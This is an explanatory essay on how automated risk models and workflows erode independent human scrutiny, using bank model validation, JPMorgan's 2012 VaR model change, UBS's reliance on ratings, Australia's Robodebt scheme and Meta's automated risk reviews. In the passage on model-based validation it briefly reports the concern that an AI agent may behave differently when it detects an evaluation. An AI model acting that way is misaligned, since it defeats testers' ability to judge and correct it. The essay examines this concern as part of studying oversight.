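# Automated risk models and the loss of independent human scrutiny in institutions

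## What a risk model is and what independent scrutiny of it is for

A risk model is a method that turns data into an estimate of how likely or how severe a bad outcome is. Banks use risk models to decide who gets a loan and how large a loss a trading desk might suffer, public agencies use them to pick out cases that need attention, and companies that build AI systems estimate what harm those systems could do. Because people act on these estimates, many institutions also employ staff to check whether the models are reliable. This checking can weaken even if no one abolishes it. Reviewers may begin to defer to the model, the institution may start measuring its own safety by the model's output, or it may hand the review to a second model.

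### Two examples

Take a lender with records of 50,000 past borrowers: their incomes, their debts, their missed payments, and whether each of them defaulted (stopped repaying) within two years. A statistician fits a formula to the records, and the formula then gives each new applicant a probability of default. Lenders usually convert the probability into a score on a fixed scale. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, give the standard formula by which banks turn such a probability into money:

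expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed at default

If an applicant has a 4% probability of default, and the lender would lose 60% of the $20,000 owed at that point, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.60 × $20,000, or $480. The lender accounts for that amount when setting the interest rate and its reserves.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a whole portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A trading desk with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one day in 100, or two or three times in a year of roughly 250 trading days. One simple way to calculate VaR is to take the price changes of the last 500 trading days, apply each day's changes to today's portfolio, rank the 500 hypothetical results and find the loss that only the five worst exceed. The figure does not show how large those five losses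 are, so a desk that loses $11 million on its bad days can report the same VaR as one that loses $300 million.

Both estimates summarise past records, and people use them as if they described the future. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, traced the danger to two sources. The model may contain an error, anywhere from the choice of data to the computer code, or people may use a sound model where it does not fit. A score fitted to salaried city workers may rank them very well and still mislead a lender who applies it to farmers. A lender can also misuse a model unintentionally if its customers change and the formula stays the same.

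### Validation

Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides this work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. This guidance from US bank regulators is non-binding and replaced the 2011 text.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the data, assumptions and developers' judgements behind the model's design. For the credit score, the validator should notice that the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the formula contains no direct evidence about the people it turned away. For VaR, the validator should check which 500 days were used, because if all of them were calm, the ranked results will not include any losses from a crisis.

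Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what then happened. If the model correctly gives 1,000 borrowers a 4% probability of default, about 40 should default. The most familiar form is backtesting, which compares past estimates with actual results, preferably from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. VaR can be compared with results every trading day, but a lender has to wait two years to learn whether a two-year default estimate was right, and by then it has relied on the model for two more years of loans.

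Ongoing monitoring checks whether products, customers or markets have changed since the developers built the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the earlier guidance, identifies validation as an important check in calm periods, because loss estimates can become too optimistic while recent data show little sign of stress. A validator who wants a change also has the least evidence to point to in calm periods, since the model's recent record looks fine.

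Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The regulators accept that an urgent business need may require using a model before it is validated, and they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

### Who does the checking

Large institutions commonly divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published the scheme as a position paper in 2013, and its *Statements of Position* now include a revised version from July 2026. The first line is the business itself, which for the credit score means the people who built it and the loan officers who use it. The second line is specialist risk and compliance staff, and *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) places model validation there. The third line is internal audit.

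The validators, who form the second of the three lines, are the only independent people who are supposed to look for most faults inside a model. Under the 2026 guidance, internal auditors generally do not repeat the validators' work; they judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. If the validators miss an error in the formula, auditors who confirm that the validation took place on schedule and with complete papers have no particular reason to find it.

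The second line also has a history of problems. Arndorfer and Minto named four weaknesses in the scheme, according to a summary of their paper by the research firm Digital Finance Analytics. Two were in the second line, where staff lacked organisational independence and skills. The other two were that risk-takers in the first line had the wrong incentives and that internal auditors assessed risk inadequately and subjectively.

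### Effective challenge

Regulators use the term "effective challenge" for scrutiny that avoids those faults, meaning critical testing of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have it changed. The 2011 guidance, which gives the fullest account of where these conditions come from, says that staff have more reason to look for faults when they work apart from the developers and when pay and office culture reward them for it. Expertise means enough technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the model. Standing comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior managers. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators put less weight on organisational structure. They said that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank arranges its risk function. They still describe effective challenge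 as the work of people independent enough to stay objective.

A model's users see its output every day and have an interest in its being right, and the Federal Reserve and OCC thought their questioning healthy. But the agencies gave several reasons not to rely on it as the main defence against errors. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, may keep quiet if a change would be expensive or would hurt their line of business, and seldom object to an error in their favour. Loan officers, for example, will complain about a score that turns away good customers, because they lose the business, but they won't complain about one that approves too many bad customers until the defaults come in. Relying on users alone will therefore tend to correct errors that make risk look too high and leave those that make it look too low.

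An invented case shows how much each condition matters. A bank builds a score for small-business loans using past records, in which the developers counted all loans renegotiated for struggling borrowers as repaid. The score therefore implies that 2% of the portfolio will default, when the true figure is nearer 5%. On $200 million of loans, with 60% lost in each default, the bank would calculate an expected loss of $2.4 million instead of about $6 million.

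Suppose the bank gives the validation to someone independent and well connected who has never built a credit model. She checks that the documentation is complete and the code runs, but does not think to ask how the developers defined "repaid", and she approves the score. If the bank instead chooses an expert who helped to design the score and whose bonus rises with the volume of lending, he notices the renegotiated loans, decides that their treatment is a reasonable convention, and approves the score. A third validator, who is both skilled and independent, finds the problem, works out the 5% and reports it. The head of lending lists her finding as an improvement for the next version and keeps using the score for two years.

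In every version of the story, the bank files a validation report and the score does not change. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point more generally. They argue that effective challenge is an adversarial process, different in kind from reading documents, and that it loses its value if any one of its elements is missing. The review that remains is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but seldom could, or seldom does, change the result.

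The case also yields a test that works for any kind of checking, human or automated. Scrutiny adds safety only if it can find an error that the model made and then change the decision. The two steps multiply:

share of errors corrected = share of errors found × share of found errors that lead to a change

A reviewer who finds 40% of a model's errors and secures a change in a quarter of those cases corrects 10% of the errors. A reviewer who finds no errors corrects none, and neither does a skilled reviewer whose findings the head of lending ignores. A review that passes the test may still not do good overall, because the reviewer can also overturn outputs that were right. A low number of changes doesn't prove that a review is nominal, since a validator who rarely asks for a correction may be looking at good models. To tell the difference, someone has to know how many errors there were to find,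 and institutions often don't.

### Case review

What people call human oversight of models is often something other than effective challenge, such as case review, in which a person checks one output of a model and may change it. For example, a loan officer might see a poor score, learn that the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, and approve the loan anyway. This is called an override, a person's decision to depart from the model's recommendation in one case.

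The officer has corrected one decision and left the formula as it was. She is also unlikely to notice what was wrong with the small-business score, because each approved loan looks ordinary. Even over a hundred loans, the error would produce five defaults instead of the two she expected, which could easily be bad luck. The fault shows up in aggregate results or in the records that the developers used, and case reviewers normally see neither. A validator, by contrast, may understand the formula perfectly but will never hear about the customer with the same name. An institution can connect the two kinds of work by collecting overrides and asking why they cluster, but someone in the second line has to collect them.

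Much of the research on people who work with model scores concerns case review rather than validation. A finding that loan officers defer to a score does not show whether validators do the same.

### Three degrees of replacement

Models can take over human judgement to different degrees, and a single institution may have all of them at once.

In the mildest arrangement, the model's output is advice and a person makes the decision, as when a loan officer reads the score along with the rest of the file. Nagaraj and Lee describe the usual principle that scrutiny should grow with the stakes, so that a model behind large, irreversible decisions needs deeper validation than one whose output is advisory and easy to override. The principle is sensible, but applying it depends on how people behave as well as on what the rules permit. If officers may depart from the score but never do, the score determines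 the decision, even though the bank has validated the model as if it were only advisory.

In the next arrangement, the model decides and a person sees only the exceptions. The lender approves every applicant who scores above 700, refuses everyone below 600 and sends the rest to an officer. Arndorfer and Minto point out that automated controls of this type can cover all the relevant data in detail, because managers need to look only at the exceptional situations. But the model also determines which cases are exceptions. If the formula wrongly treats renegotiated loans as repaid, a business with that history may score 720, and the system approves it without an officer seeing the file. This kind of review can catch errors only in the cases the model refers to an officer, so it misses errors that make a bad loan look normal.

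At the furthest degree of automation, one model tests another. Validators have long compared a model's estimates with those of an alternative model, and in 2026 the regulators accepted that for some models such benchmarking may be more practical than examining the theory. A person still reads the comparison and decides how to respond. The newer possibility is that a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read documents, reason in words and write assessments, reviews the documentation and drafts the validation report. Automation would then extend to effective challenge, whereas before it had displaced only the checking of individual cases.

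The conditions for effective challenge still apply when an automated system does the review, but they are harder to verify. The system may well have the expertise. Its independence is less clear, because it may share assumptions, data and methods with the model under review, and regulators already warn that models with any of these in common can go wrong at the same time. Its standing has to come from a person who will act on its report. Nagaraj and Lee see a further problem, which they think has no parallel in banking, when the model under test is an AI agent that takes actions as well as producing estimates. The agent may behave differently when it detects an evaluation, and so pass the test but fail in use, whereas a credit-scoring model gives the validator the same score it gives the loan officer.

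## How a model's output becomes the limit it is judged by

Banks limit how much risk each part of the business may take, and they often set these limits in terms of a risk model's output. A trading desk might be allowed a one-day 99% VaR of up to $10 million. The model then determines whether the desk is within its limit, so the desk has a stake in which model the bank uses.

Suppose the desk holds $430 million of bonds. The model assumes that daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical day's movement) of 1%. On a bell curve, a 1-in-100 loss lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which gives a simple formula:

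VaR = amount held × standard deviation × 2.33

The result is $430 million × 0.01 × 2.33, or about $10 million, so the desk is at its limit. The traders see an opportunity and buy until they hold $600 million. Measured VaR rises to $14 million, and the risk department sends a breach notice.

The traders could sell $170 million of bonds, perhaps at a poor price, or ask a senior manager for a higher limit and justify it. They could also argue that the model is too cautious because its data include a few wild weeks that are unlikely to recur. If the model's owners accept a standard deviation of 0.6%, measured VaR drops to $8.4 million. The desk is then back within its limit without selling any bonds, and it can keep buying until it holds about $715 million. Whichever model the bank uses, a 5% fall in prices would cost $30 million on the $600 million holding and nearly $36 million on the larger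 one.

The desk's return to compliance is no evidence that the model improved, because the new estimate clears the breach notice whether it is better or worse than the old one. The proposals are also biased, since a desk that has hit its limit has no reason to suggest a change that would raise its measured risk. The traders may still be right about the wild weeks. Models do sometimes overstate risk, and a bank that never let anyone correct them would have bad limits.

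### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

In 2012 this happened at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's Synthetic Credit Portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes as companies become more or less likely to default. The bank's own task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a long report on the portfolio in early 2013.

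In late 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce another model-based figure, its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank needs. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost about $500 million. They instead bought positions meant to offset the ones they already had, and the portfolio's net size tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to the Senate subcommittee.

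The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had a limit of $125 million. Both used a 95% VaR, the loss expected to be exceeded on one day in 20. In mid-January the CIO broke its own limit and pushed the bank over the firmwide one. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and his senior colleagues received breach notices for several days running. They also learned that the CIO had a new VaR model close to approval, which staff expected to cut the office's figure by about 44%. Dimon agreed to a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) confirmed that the bank had raised the firmwide limit in anticipation of the lower figures. At the end of January the new model came into use, and the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders were still adding to the portfolio.

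A trader who thought the existing model too conservative asked an analyst who reported to him to build a replacement. According to the task force, the analyst had never built a VaR model before and got too little support. According to an anonymous account on the website Forensic Legibility, the main flaw was that the bank checked whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that it would make the people proposing it look less risky.

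JPMorgan did have independent validators, the Model Review Group. They concentrated on the method and on test results that the CIO supplied. The CIO told them it lacked the data for a full comparison with past profits and losses, and they accepted one that covered only some of the days in a two-month period. They noticed that staff ran the model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets, and they called the process error-prone. They still approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but the CIO did not do so. The task force also found some evidence that the validators had hurried because the CIO, which was in breach of its limit, wanted the model quickly.

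### The spreadsheet error

The error was in that part of the process. The model used changes in certain market rates, including the yearly rate of default that prices implied for a company. The analyst meant to measure each change as a percentage of the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

Suppose the implied default rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The difference is 0.2 and the average of the two rates is 2.1, so the correct calculation is:

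0.2 ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%

The sum of the two rates is 4.2, so the spreadsheet produced:

0.2 ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every movement the formula calculated. If a position loses $1 million for each 1% rise in the default rate, the correct figure implies a loss of $9.5 million and the spreadsheet's figure implies $4.8 million. The error could not average out over many days because it halved rises and falls alike, which made the market look half as volatile as it was.

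Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) described spreadsheet errors as very common, since users can mistype data or formulas and colleagues can add mistakes as a file circulates. The task force did not conclude that the spreadsheet error in this case explained the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million. It could not establish whether the error had affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in the model's correlations would have offset part of the effect.

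Someone should have been suspicious when measured risk suddenly halved in a growing portfolio. But staff had already told senior managers to expect a 44% drop, so the result looked roughly as expected. An error of the same size in the other direction would have put the CIO in breach of its limit, and the traders would probably have checked the spreadsheet line by line. Forensic Legibility notes that people disputed whether the mistake was an accident that happened to help the CIO or something worse. But an honest mistake is enough to explain the outcome if people look hard only for the errors that hurt them.

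### How much the model change mattered

The CIO had other limits, and its staff ignored or disputed those too. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory thresholds between January and the end of April 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio's value could change after a very small move in credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers. That measure involves much less modelling than VaR. By mid-April the CIO was over the limit by more than 1,000%, and its staff had argued that the measure was misleading and that the bank should replace it. Early in the year another bank model, used for capital requirements, put the portfolio's possible loss over 12 months at $6.3 billion, and a senior risk officer in the CIO wrote that the numbers looked like garbage.

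The OCC, an outside supervisor that had helped write the 2011 guidance on model risk, also missed the change. It received routine reports of the VaR breaches and the new model, and the subcommittee criticised it for failing to question either.

In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. On 10 May it went back to the old model, restated the average as $129 million and announced a loss of about $2 billion. By the end of the year the loss had reached at least $6.2 billion. Days after the 10 May announcement, *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that some experts thought VaR had played no part in the losses, while others thought it had contributed to them.

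There is a fairly good case that the new model made little difference to the loss. A one-day VaR of $132 million would not have prepared anyone for a loss of $6.2 billion over several months, and managers who had tolerated hundreds of breaches might have tolerated a few dozen more. But the VaR breach was the one that had reached the chief executive. Under the old model, this one office's VaR averaged $129 million in the first quarter, above the $125 million limit for the whole bank. If that model had stayed in use, the notices would probably have kept coming while the portfolio tripled. No one can say whether Dimon would have acted on a thirtieth notice, which the new model kept him from receiving.

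### Rules that give models authority

JPMorgan had set its own VaR limits and could change them. Capital rules go further by attaching legal consequences to a model's output. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the standards, which national authorities then turn into law.

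In 1996 the committee let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses, provided a supervisor approved the model. The basic requirement was at least three times the average VaR, measured at 99% over ten days, with a higher multiple for banks whose losses exceeded their estimates too often. Banks could convert a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. A bank with an average one-day VaR of $10 million therefore needed:

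$10 million × 3.16 × 3 = $95 million

If a new model gives an average of $5 million for the same positions, the requirement falls to about $47 million. Shareholders' money is expensive, so the bank gains from the new model even if no desk is near its limit. In 2004 the committee extended the approach to ordinary lending by allowing approved banks to use their own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default. Later agreements added estimates based on periods of stress and set a minimum for the capital requirements that banks calculate with models.

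In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German loans to test what banks did with this freedom. The default rates that banks estimated for regulatory purposes were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. If so, the lenders used their own judgement to set prices but left it out of the estimates they gave the regulator. The study is also better evidence of a general pattern than the JPMorgan case, which covers one office in one bad year.

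A bank can also use an outside model. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade debts by how likely the holder is to get paid, with AAA as the top grade on Standard & Poor's scale, and rules that refer to these ratings let buyers rely on the grade instead of their own analysis. Under the simpler of the Basel Committee's 2004 methods, the capital a bank needed for securities backed by pools of loans depended on the rating, whether or not the bank had examined any of the loans. For $100 million of these securities, it needed $1.6 million of capital if the rating was AAA, $8 million if it was BBB and $28 million if it was BB.

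Many pension funds and insurers wrote similar terms into their investment mandates. A fund manager who may hold only AAA debt has a reason to choose whichever AAA security pays more. It may well pay more because other investors consider it riskier, but under the mandate all AAA debt counts as equally safe. Sellers have an incentive to rearrange a pool of loans until the rating agency's model gives most of it the top grade. By 2010 the ratings of many mortgage securities had failed, largely because the models behind them had not allowed for a nationwide fall in house prices. That year the US Congress ordered federal agencies to remove their reliance on ratings from their regulations.

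### UBS and the top rating

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, lost heavily on those securities, and in April 2008 it published a *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* to explain why. Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank’s failings* put the losses at $37 billion and listed faults the bank admitted, including relying too much on credit ratings and lacking a comprehensive assessment of its risk from subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records.

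Much of the damage came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts and pays its investors in order of rank, so the top rank loses money only after the lower ones have lost everything. UBS held large amounts of the top rank, which was rated AAA. The pooled debts were often lower-ranked slices of other securities backed by subprime mortgages. The bank's market-risk controllers relied on the AAA rating and did not examine the underlying mortgages. UBS told its shareholders that this seemed to have been common in the industry.

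The rating also affected the bank's VaR, because it determined which price history the model applied to a position. Prices of AAA securities of this type had fluctuated very little over the previous five years, so top-ranked CDO holdings added little to measured VaR, even where the bank had bought no protection against losses on them. If that history implies a standard deviation of 0.05% a day (an invented figure), the formula from the start of this section allows a desk with a VaR limit of $10 million to hold about $8.6 billion of the securities, compared with $430 million of the bonds with a standard deviation of 1%. A 5% fall in the price of the $8.6 billion holding would cost the desk about $430 million.

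These controllers were second-line staff, formally independent of the traders, but this independence did not help much because their measure of risk had the rating agencies' judgement built into it. When they checked a position against its VaR limit, they were partly checking the rating against itself. A controller who wanted to object would have had to set aside both the rating and the VaR figure and assess the underlying mortgages.

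UBS's traders did not need to change any model, because the existing one already left them room under their risk limits. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the teams that dealt in CDOs and mortgage securities still asked for higher limits in 2007, while the bank's own analysts were warning about the subprime market. The article also says that senior managers in the investment bank failed to demand risk assessments from those teams.

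A limit had even helped bring UBS into this market. Varma, in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, cites a passage about the bank's liquidity reserve, the assets it keeps to raise cash quickly. Around the end of 2002, UBS's credit-risk staff lowered their internal rating for Japan. The desk running the reserve had to reduce its large holding of Japanese government bonds, and it set up a portfolio of US asset-backed securities, which are claims on pools of mortgages and other loans. By the bank's own ratings, this made the reserve safer. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), then the country's banking regulator, described how the crisis spread from subprime mortgages to other US housing debt and then to securities backed by car loans and equipment leases. A reserve spread across several types of US consumer debt would have looked diversified to anyone judging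 it by labels and ratings.

### The case for limits in model units

Still, there are good reasons to write limits in a model's units, and the obvious alternatives have failed too. A limit on the sum invested treats $100 million of short-term government debt like $100 million of shares in a biotechnology start-up, which gives traders a reason to fill their allowance with the riskiest assets. Capital rules had the same fault under the Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988. Banks needed as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one, so they had a reason to prefer the shaky borrower, who paid more interest. VaR puts bonds, shares and currencies on one scale, so the board can compare desks, and a desk can't escape its limit just by switching products.

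Consistency also protects risk staff. A manager who merely feels that a successful trader has gone too far will often lose the argument, because the trader has a record of profits and probably knows more about the market. If the limit is $95 million and the model's figure is $100 million, the notice goes out without anyone having to win that argument first.

The JPMorgan case partly supports this. The limit worked as intended in January 2012, when the notices reached the top of the bank within days and nobody had to accuse the traders. But the CIO's staff disputed a much simpler limit as readily as they disputed an elaborate model, so simpler measures alone would not have protected the bank. The UBS case is a problem for anyone who would rather trust human opinion. Its analysts formed an independent view of subprime mortgages, but the trading teams kept asking for higher limits. A formal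 limit that reflected the analysts' view would have been harder to ignore.

The defence does not address control over the number. A limit in model units is hard to argue away only if changing the model is at least as difficult as raising the limit. At JPMorgan, a temporary $15 million increase in the limit needed the chief executive's approval, while a model change that cut measured risk by $66 million went through a technical review in which the CIO supplied the test results. Comparability is also a weak defence in the UBS case. Ratings make sense for an investor with small holdings in thousands of securities, who could not study them all. UBS held billions of dollars of one kind of security, and examining the underlying mortgages would have cost a tiny fraction of what it stood to lose.

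## How automated workflows reduce reviewers to supplying inputs

When a bank sets limits in a model's units, a risk officer still reads the figure and can object to it. Some institutions have gone further and automated the whole process, from the first form to the decision. Most of the people still involved supply answers for the system to score, and few are in a position to ask whether it scores the right things.

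Suppose a software company requires a risk review before any new feature goes live. An engineer answers 30 questions on a form, and a system turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A feature that scores below 60 goes live at once. If the score is 60 or more, a specialist examines the feature and may ask for changes or block it.

A doubt can get lost at the first step. One engineer is building a map of friends' recent photos and worries that a stranger could use it to work out where a teenager lives. The form asks whether the feature collects new personal data. The map uses only data the company already has, so she correctly answers "no". The score comes out at 35, and the map goes live without anyone hearing about her worry. If she had sat down with a reviewer, she might have mentioned it, or the reviewer might have asked. A box for comments would help only if someone reads the comments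 on forms that score 35. Anyone who audits the file later will find 30 accurate answers and no record of her worry.

### What moves the threshold

In principle, the company should review a feature whenever the review is worth more than it costs:

value of a review = chance of a serious problem × chance that the reviewer finds it × cost of the problem

Suppose features scoring around 60 have a 1% chance of a serious problem, a reviewer would find half of these problems, and each one costs $200,000. A review is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $1,000. If a review costs $500 in specialist time, the company should review these features and probably some with slightly lower scores.

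The number of specialists can end up setting the threshold instead. If the company has ten specialists and each can review 200 features a year, they can cover the riskiest fifth of 10,000 features. If the number of features doubles and the company hires nobody, they can cover only the riskiest tenth, so a manager raises the threshold from 60 to 75 to clear the queue. Features that score between 60 and 75 are as risky as before, and reviewing them is still worth the money. Pressure for speed also pushes the threshold up, because engineers complain about every day they wait for approval, while nobody complains about a missed problem until it causes damage.

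A higher threshold also hides the mistakes it causes, because the company learns what a specialist would find in a feature only if a specialist reviews it. The company could send specialists a random sample of low-scoring features, but reviewing them would take up some of the time the manager was trying to save.

Thresholds are still reasonable. Most of the 10,000 forms will describe trivial changes, and specialists who had to read every form would have little time left for the dangerous changes.

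### What Australian officers used to check

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from current and former welfare recipients under a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. DHS treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an overpayment. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient for an explanation. If that didn't resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more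 exact pay details. DHS could raise a debt only after these steps.

In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or roughly 289,000 a year, about 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. It expected this measure to provide most of the $1.7 billion that a wider package of welfare measures would save over five years. Those savings depended on keeping DHS staff out of the process. The commission pointed out that officers had already reviewed the most promising files for those years and had probably found most of the money. A mismatch in the remaining files was weaker evidence of a debt, and DHS planned to process most of those files without an officer.

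### How averaging produced false debts

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Employers reported a total for a longer period, which could be the whole financial year. DHS's system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and checked whether the result would have reduced the benefit.

Take a woman who earns $1,560 a fortnight for ten fortnights, $15,600 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 16 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, declares this correctly and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Assume, to keep the rates simple, that recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. If the employer gives the whole year as the period, the system calculates:

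average income = $15,600 ÷ 26 = $600 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = ($600 − $100) × 0.5 = $250 a fortnight

supposed debt = $250 × 16 = $4,000

DHS calculates that she owes $4,400, including a 10% penalty, when she actually owes nothing. Her declarations and the employer's total were both accurate. The whole error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight, which would have been fine for someone with a steady job all year. DHS had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real pay.

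### How the burden of proof moved

Under the old procedure, DHS had to find out whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, it sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If a recipient didn't reply or provide details that DHS accepted, the system averaged the employer's figure and raised the debt.

People could need payslips from five years earlier as evidence, although DHS's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file, which were often out of date. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number, and officers had instructions to direct people to the website. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have foreseen that most debts would be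 based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Replying to the letter did not always help. It asked people to confirm the employer's name and the total, and the woman in the example would have confirmed the $15,600 because it was right. DHS did not warn people that its system would then spread that amount across the year.

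In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. It had not properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens on users. By December the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

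Automation was only part of the problem. A manual version of the scheme in 2015 also raised debts from employers' figures when people failed to respond, and the rule was just as unlawful when an officer applied it. But an officer who phoned the woman would have quickly learned that she had worked for only ten fortnights. Automation removed that call and let DHS repeat the mistake thousands of times a week.

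### What happened to the legal warnings

In late 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging might conflict with the law's requirement to use actual fortnightly income. In January 2015 an official drafted an email warning that neither policy nor legislation supported the proposal, but someone later toned down the wording, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

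In February DHS officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the departments should develop it and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March the departments had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. They did not mention averaging, and they falsely claimed that DHS would assess income as before. The commission found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, the journal of an Australian law society.

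After the outcry over wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in 2017. A DSS lawyer wrote new advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", citing no statute or case. DSS sent this to the Ombudsman and produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. He decided not to question the scheme's legal basis in his report, and DHS employees contributed heavily to it. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

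Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled a number of debts calculated from averaged income because an average could not by itself prove what anyone had earned. Their objection was to the method, but DHS applied the rulings only to the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, few outsiders could notice the pattern.

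In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends requiring departments either to finalise such drafts within three months or to record why they have not.

Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. Then the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged data were not enough. In November 2019, about five years after the first legal advice, DHS stopped raising debts from averaged data alone. The government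 later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is automating the harder judgement of how a new feature might harm its users. Until recently, people did almost all of these reviews, and a product team could not release an update until the reviewers approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents, obtained by the US broadcaster NPR, in which the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

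Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but the team can choose to ask for it if a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

That gives the people who want to launch partial control over the threshold. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they release products. He said some self-assessments of this kind had already become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Bank regulators gave much the same reasons in 2011 for not relying on a model's users to find its errors.

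Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) raise a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for EPIC, a US privacy group. They argue that an AI system can only repeat patterns from past assessments, so it will approve whatever Meta used to approve and miss new risks. The point about past approvals is good if Meta trained its system on them. The claim that AI cannot identify a new risk is too strong for language models, which can raise objections that nobody listed for them, and Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji did not test Meta's system. They also give an example that counts against human review, in which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

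Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that staff write down in advance the decisions that need no nuanced discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and a system applies them, while any issue that the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

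Sherman and NPR could both be right, because people can write every rule while the system applies those rules to features that no reviewer has looked at. People wrote the averaging rule at DHS, for example. Sherman's safeguard also depends on someone or something detecting an issue that the rules don't cover. It would not have caught the photo map, because each question on the form had a correct answer.

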